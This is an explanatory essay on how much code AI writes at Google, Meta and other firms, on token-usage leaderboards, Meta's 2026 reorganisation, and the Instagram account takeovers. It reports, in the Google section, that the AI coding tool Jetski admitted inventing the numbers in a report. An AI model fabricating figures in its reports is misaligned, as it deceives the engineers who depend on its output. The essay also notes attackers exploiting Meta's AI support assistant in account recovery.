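AI's share of code can also be high because it writes extra code, rather than because it replaces what people used to write. John Gruber returned to Amodei's forecast a year later in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026). He had expected to laugh at it, but thought AI might well be writing more than 90% of new lines. He suggested that people might be writing about as much code as before, while AI produced ten times as much for apps and services that nobody would otherwise have built. Gruber had no data for this, but under those assumptions AI's share would be about 91% without any fall in human output.

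### Why engineering judgment becomes more valuable

Orosz expected some skills to lose value, including building prototypes, knowing several programming languages and completing well-defined tickets, which are a staple of mid-level work. In February he reported that engineering leaders were privately worried about mid-career engineers, who had less experience than senior engineers and got less out of AI tools than new graduates.

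In the outline of his January article, Orosz listed other skills he expected to become more valuable, including the abilities of a technical lead, a sense of what the product needs, and solid engineering rather than just coding. He also warned that more generated code would lead to more problems and that weak engineering practices would "start to hurt sooner". Suppose a team asks an agent to add group subscriptions. The agent may write working code within minutes, but someone still has to decide what happens to the group when the person paying for it leaves. When the feature took two weeks to write, the team had time to notice that question. If the team ships five features in those two weeks, it has five times as many such decisions to get right.

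Two days after the January article, Orosz (2026) wrote in *The Pulse #158* that much about the more capable agents was still unknown, and that using them for legal advice had made him "more bullish" about his own profession. Cherny made a similar case in February when he explained why Anthropic still hired developers. In a statement that Willison also recorded, he said that someone had to prompt the Claudes, talk to customers and decide what to build next.

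Figures Laura Tacho presented at the February conference give this argument some support. Some companies using AI had twice as many incidents affecting customers, while others had half as many. Tacho attributed the difference to AI amplifying whatever practices a company already has. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, since companies with good practices may also have chosen easier uses for AI. Although 92% of developers now used AI coding assistants at least monthly, the average time saved was about four hours a week, much the same as the survey estimate Orosz had reported in mid-2025.

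Judgment can become more valuable without creating more jobs. In February, Orosz called smaller engineering teams "a certainty" after around 20 engineering leaders told him that their teams were shrinking. One described teams of six to ten people becoming teams of three or four. "Certainty" seems too strong, because Atlassian's chief technology officer, Rajeev Rajan, said at the same conference that some of his teams wrote no code by hand and were producing more, sometimes two to five times as much, without necessarily getting smaller.

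Amodei accepts that the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of its effect on jobs. In early 2026, he told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that his 90% forecast had come true "at least at some places", but called it "a very weak criterion". He explained that AI could write every line and still not do all of an engineer's other tasks, and that even if it did, engineers could move to higher-level work. He still expects demand for software engineers to fall by 90% eventually.

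He and Orosz therefore differ mainly over how long human judgment will stay scarce. Anthropic tested models' judgment by asking them to choose the next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. A separate Claude judged the best model's choice better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

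## Spring to December 2026: higher figures, and AI use as a target for staff

On 22 April 2026 Sundar Pichai announced that AI now generated about 75% of Google's new code, "approved by engineers". Semafor reported that the share had been 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025. The rise from 50% to 75% means that AI went from writing one line for every line written by a person to writing three. Google's engineers may have been typing much less by April, or the rise may partly reflect extra code or a change in what Google counts. Pichai described the work as "truly agentic", with engineers directing groups of AI agents, so agents probably account for much of the rise.

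Orosz seems not to have commented on the 75% figure. The phrase he had singled out in 2024, "reviewed and accepted by engineers", had by then become "approved by engineers". The two may mean the same thing, since engineers at Google approve changes through code review. But an engineer can approve a change without reading it closely, and by 2026 Orosz was hearing that many did.

Pichai also said that engineers and agents had finished a complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. Semafor called such comparisons over time "pretty impossible to fact-check". Migrations, which move existing code to a new system or library, suit AI unusually well because the old code already shows what the new code has to do. They can also produce a lot of code, so a few large ones could raise Google's AI-written share without changing most engineers' daily work.

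Snap reported a figure of 65% that month and immediately cut its planned headcount, and Meta was aiming for about Google's level by the middle of the year. In a broader survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The survey can't be used to check Google's figure because it covers an earlier period and also counts assisted code.

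### What Google's engineers described

In a mid-2026 conference talk, Orosz said that Google had built its Gemini models into all of its internal engineering tools, but that adoption lagged because Gemini was weaker than the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. He said engineers could use Claude Code only indirectly. These remarks come from a third-party summary, YouTube Summaries' *The state of AI and software engineering in mid-2026* (2026), so the wording may not be his. Some Google DeepMind staff did have permission to use Claude Code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

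Lagging adoption and a 75% share are compatible. Google may have lagged only behind AI start-ups. AI can also write a high share of a company's code even when many engineers use it little, if others use it heavily.

The technology news site 404 Media found more open frustration on Google's internal message board in May 2026. One post, which more than 400 employees upvoted, showed output from Jetski, the company's AI coding tool, that included an admission that it had invented the numbers in a report. Another contrasted a cheerful engineer generating massive changes with the miserable colleagues who had to review them. People use jokes to complain rather than to praise, and 400 people are a tiny part of Google's workforce, so the posts can't show how common these problems were.

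One Google employee told 404 Media that AI had relieved the pressure on writing code but that "everything else has become the bottleneck", including testing, build times and human review. The employee also described pressure to "inflate counter factual metrics", meaning estimates of how long a project would have taken without AI. Pichai had made this kind of comparison about the migration. A Google spokesperson replied that the company encourages engineers to criticise its tools, refines them in response, and considers it critical to keep "humans in the loop".

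By October Pichai was saying that AI influenced almost all code at Google, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* (2026). This wording is as loose as his wording in April 2025, so it does not mean the 75% figure had risen. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that he also said the percentage of code written by AI was no longer relevant and that Google now tracked productivity and quality. Laura Tacho had made much the same argument in Orosz's newsletter a year earlier.

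### Tokenmaxxing at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce

While executives were announcing how much of their companies' code AI wrote, several large companies had begun to track how much AI each employee used. They counted tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage. A token is roughly a short word or part of a word. In April 2026 Orosz reported on "tokenmaxxing", using AI to raise one's token count whether or not the work needs it.

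An employee at Meta built a leaderboard from the usage data of more than 85,000 staff. It listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". The Information reported that Meta's employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Orosz put the cost at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices. He assumed that Meta paid less, but estimated that the bill could still exceed $100 million.

The lower number is easier to believe. The higher one works out at about $15 per million tokens. Orosz later quoted list prices for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 of $5 per million tokens the model reads and $25 per million it writes. He also quoted data from Cursor showing that models read about 90% of its tokens and wrote the rest. With that mix, Meta's tokens would cost about $420 million before any discount, and reusing text the model had already processed would lower the bill much further.

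Orosz attributed much of the spending to "senseless" tokenmaxxing. His evidence was a few conversations with engineers at Meta, who described an internal agent that consumed huge numbers of tokens for little result and said that people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work. Their accounts show that waste existed, but not how much of the spending it made up. One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra usage as training data for its next coding model. Meta took the leaderboard down within days of the press report.

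Engineers kept up the practice out of fear. In a spring conversation summarised in AI Engineer's *Software Engineering + AI* (2026), Orosz said that managers at Meta could cite token counts in performance reviews, alongside measures such as impact and code changes. A low count could make a struggling engineer look as if they weren't trying. He cautioned that the people he had spoken to didn't represent all of Meta.

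Microsoft had run its own leaderboard since January. Some of its most senior engineers ranked in the top five, and vice-presidents who spent most of their days in meetings made the top 20. A newer engineer told Orosz, "I'm not ashamed to say I need to do tokenmaxxing", and described asking AI questions that the documentation already answered, having it prototype features nobody intended to build, and giving it tasks that would have been much faster to do by hand.

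Salesforce showed employees a minimum expected spend, which one week was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. It also let them look up their colleagues' spending. Some engineers looked up the average and spent slightly more. Others asked the AI tools to build whole products unrelated to their jobs, to use up tokens.

Orosz compared this with the old practice of judging programmers by how many lines of code they wrote. Programmers could inflate that number with repetitive or throwaway code, and the best ones often solved problems with very little code. He saw "very few rational reasons" for any company to reward token use.

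### How a target could raise the AI-written share

The comparison with lines of code applies even more directly to the AI-written share of code, because that share is usually measured in lines or characters. The Microsoft engineer said that the company's dashboards tracked both this share and token use. Neither Orosz nor the engineer says that tokenmaxxing has inflated any company's share, so what follows is inference.

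Of the engineer's three habits, asking questions about documentation uses tokens but produces no code, so it doesn't change the share. A discarded prototype raises the share only if the company counts all the code AI generates, rather than just merged code. Giving AI a task that is quicker by hand raises the share by either count if the agent eventually succeeds, even though the work takes longer. A company's token use and AI-written share could therefore both rise while its engineers became slower. TechSpot reported that Google, too, ties AI use to performance reviews in some cases, but there is no evidence of how much this contributed to its 75% figure.

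A few heavy users can also raise the share without anyone gaming it. In mid-2026 Orosz reported usage data from Cursor showing that the median user generated about 700 lines of code a week with its tool. A user at the 90th percentile generated about 9,000, and the top 1% generated 30,000 to 40,000.

In a hypothetical company with 100 engineers, 90 use AI to generate 700 lines of code a week each, nine generate 9,000 each and one generates 35,000. Everyone also types 700 lines a week by hand. AI writes half of the code for each of the 90 typical engineers, but across the company it writes 179,000 of 249,000 lines, or 72%. The ten heaviest users raise the figure from 50% to 72% and account for nearly two-thirds of the AI-generated code.

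The example is simplified: many engineers fall between the median and the 90th percentile, Cursor's data come from many companies, and generated lines may never reach production. But it shows why a share of about three-quarters doesn't mean a typical engineer has AI write three-quarters of their code. Orosz wondered whether the top 1% were working on new projects, avoiding ready-made libraries or tokenmaxxing, and whether they also produced 45 times as many bugs as the median user.

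Orosz was most interested in another finding, that the proportion of Cursor users who let agents commit code without a manual step had risen from 10% to around 40% within about a month. He took this to mean that these developers no longer checked the code themselves. That goes a little too far, because someone may still review a commit before it is merged.

### The case for leaderboards

Supporters of leaderboards argue that people have to use a new tool before they can learn what it is good for. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), written for DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, takes this argument seriously. About 30% of developers trust AI output little or not at all, and a leaderboard can get some of them to experiment. It can also identify colleagues with unusually effective methods, who can then teach others. Conaway nevertheless concludes that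 the drawbacks are greater. They include wasted money, poorly reviewed code, and developers who keep their best prompts to themselves to stay ahead. Conaway relies partly on Orosz for reports of gaming, so the two sources are not fully independent.

Orosz gave the online-shop company Shopify as a favourable example. It built a token leaderboard in 2025, when its developers were mostly still experimenting, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, looked at what the heaviest users were doing with the tools. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition and added automatic cut-offs for sudden spikes in spending. Thawar found it more useful to look at which developers had the highest cost per token, because they were often doing complex work.

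An engineering manager at a healthcare company of about 500 people told Orosz that the company had a monthly leaderboard of AI spending and wanted developers to spend more. Its traffic was growing more than tenfold a year, and the same team was handling it. The manager credited the AI tools, but the traffic growth doesn't show whether the leaderboard helped.

Orosz understood why managers had pushed engineers to use AI. At a gathering in Amsterdam before Opus 4.5 came out, a technology chief had complained that engineers had AI subscriptions but rarely used them. The argument for pushing was strongest then. By February 2026, nearly all the developers in Tacho's figures were using AI assistants, so far fewer people were left to persuade. A leaderboard could still help developers use AI better, but a raw token count only measures how much they use it.

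### Zuckerberg's forecast and Meta's reorganisation

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg forecast software that would act as "a sort of mid-level engineer" and, eventually, AI engineers that would replace people. Meta's leaders later planned for something close to that replacement. According to a Reuters report that Orosz discussed in about August 2026, they met at Zuckerberg's compound in Hawaii in January 2026 and drew up Project OT, for Organization Transformation. The plan would have shrunk many teams by 60% through layoffs and transfers, with one wave in May and another in November.

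Meta laid off 10% of its staff on 20 May. The night before, it had stopped planning the November cuts, according to an internal document that Reuters reviewed. Orosz suspected that the full plan would have cut 30% to 40% of the company.

Meta also moved thousands of engineers to work that it called data labelling. Many had to invent a programming task, write tests for it, then read and criticise the code that AI models produced. Orosz reported that most of those he spoke to found this repetitive, though one enjoyed it. His figures for how many people moved vary by date and group.

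| When Orosz gave the figure | Group | Share reassigned |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-June 2026 | Engineers on core teams | 30–50% |
| Mid-June 2026 | All Meta engineers | About one in five or six |
| June 2026 talk, as summarised | Instagram's trust-and-safety staff | 40% |
| About August 2026 | Engineers on infrastructure and product teams | 20–30% |

He doesn't explain why the range for product and infrastructure teams fell between June and August. The company-wide figure is based on his estimate that 4,000 to 5,000 of about 25,000 engineers (16% to 20%) had moved.

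Reuters reported some of the leadership's reasoning. Executives had visited start-ups in Asia and admired how they organised their work around AI. An internal presentation showed teams of three to five people doing work that had taken 10 to 20. Orosz suspected that Zuckerberg feared a nimbler start-up would do to Meta what Facebook had done to Myspace.

Orosz agreed that teams were getting smaller and that a small team can decide faster, but he objected to imposing the change on an established company within a year. People who leave take their knowledge of particular systems with them. If one member of a five-person team is on holiday, one is ill and one has an appointment, two people have to do everything. He thought a healthy on-call rota, in which engineers take turns responding to alerts, needs at least six people. Small teams could share a rota, but their engineers would then have to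 repair systems they didn't know well. He expected the best engineers to leave first, because they had the most offers.

Orosz reported that some teams that did lose 30% to 40% of their people struggled to cope. This is weak evidence against AI's ability to replace engineers, because losing key colleagues at a few days' notice would damage almost any team. The cancellation doesn't show that the AI had failed either, because Reuters described employees in "open revolt" at the time, which could also explain it. Still, Meta was using thousands of experienced engineers to train a coding model, which suggests it didn't yet have the AI engineer it wanted.

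### The Instagram account takeovers

At the end of May 2026, attackers took over some Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House account, by exploiting a weakness in how Meta's AI support assistant handled account recovery. Meta fixed the problem on 1 June, and its security chief, Guy Rosen, announced his departure the next day.

Those events were public, but Orosz learned about their possible causes from people inside Meta, who told him that Instagram's trust-and-safety team had lost around half its staff to data labelling and layoffs. They also said that changes written by AI and reviewed only by another AI had become very common over the previous two months. In his June article, he used the safer wording that the change behind the takeovers "looked like one of these". According to YouTube Summaries, he stated as fact in the later talk that AI had written and reviewed the code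 without any human involvement.

Orosz went further and suggested, without direct evidence, that Rosen might have left because Meta had ignored warnings about weakening the security teams. He quotes no response from Meta on the cause, and in mid-June he noted that the company hadn't published a postmortem, although it had done so after a major outage in 2021. In response to anger about the reorganisation, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, admitted to staff that the company had handled it badly, according to a Wired report that Orosz cites, and Meta let employees pause keystroke tracking for up to 30 minutes.

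If the insiders are right, Meta was releasing some code changes without the human review that Orosz had valued in Pichai's October 2024 statement, just as the company lost many of the people who would normally notice a problem after release. A human reviewer might have asked whether the assistant should have that much power over accounts. But human reviewers miss security flaws too, and one incident can't show how much more often AI reviewers miss them.

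Orosz thought Meta's engineers had probably lowered their standards because they expected to recover quickly from failures. A quick repair is often enough when a button stops working, but it doesn't undo a break-in. According to the summary of his talk, OpenAI made a similar distinction, allowing AI-only review for some code but keeping human reviewers for critical parts. Amazon's cloud business began requiring senior engineers to review AI-generated changes after an AI coding tool caused a major outage there.
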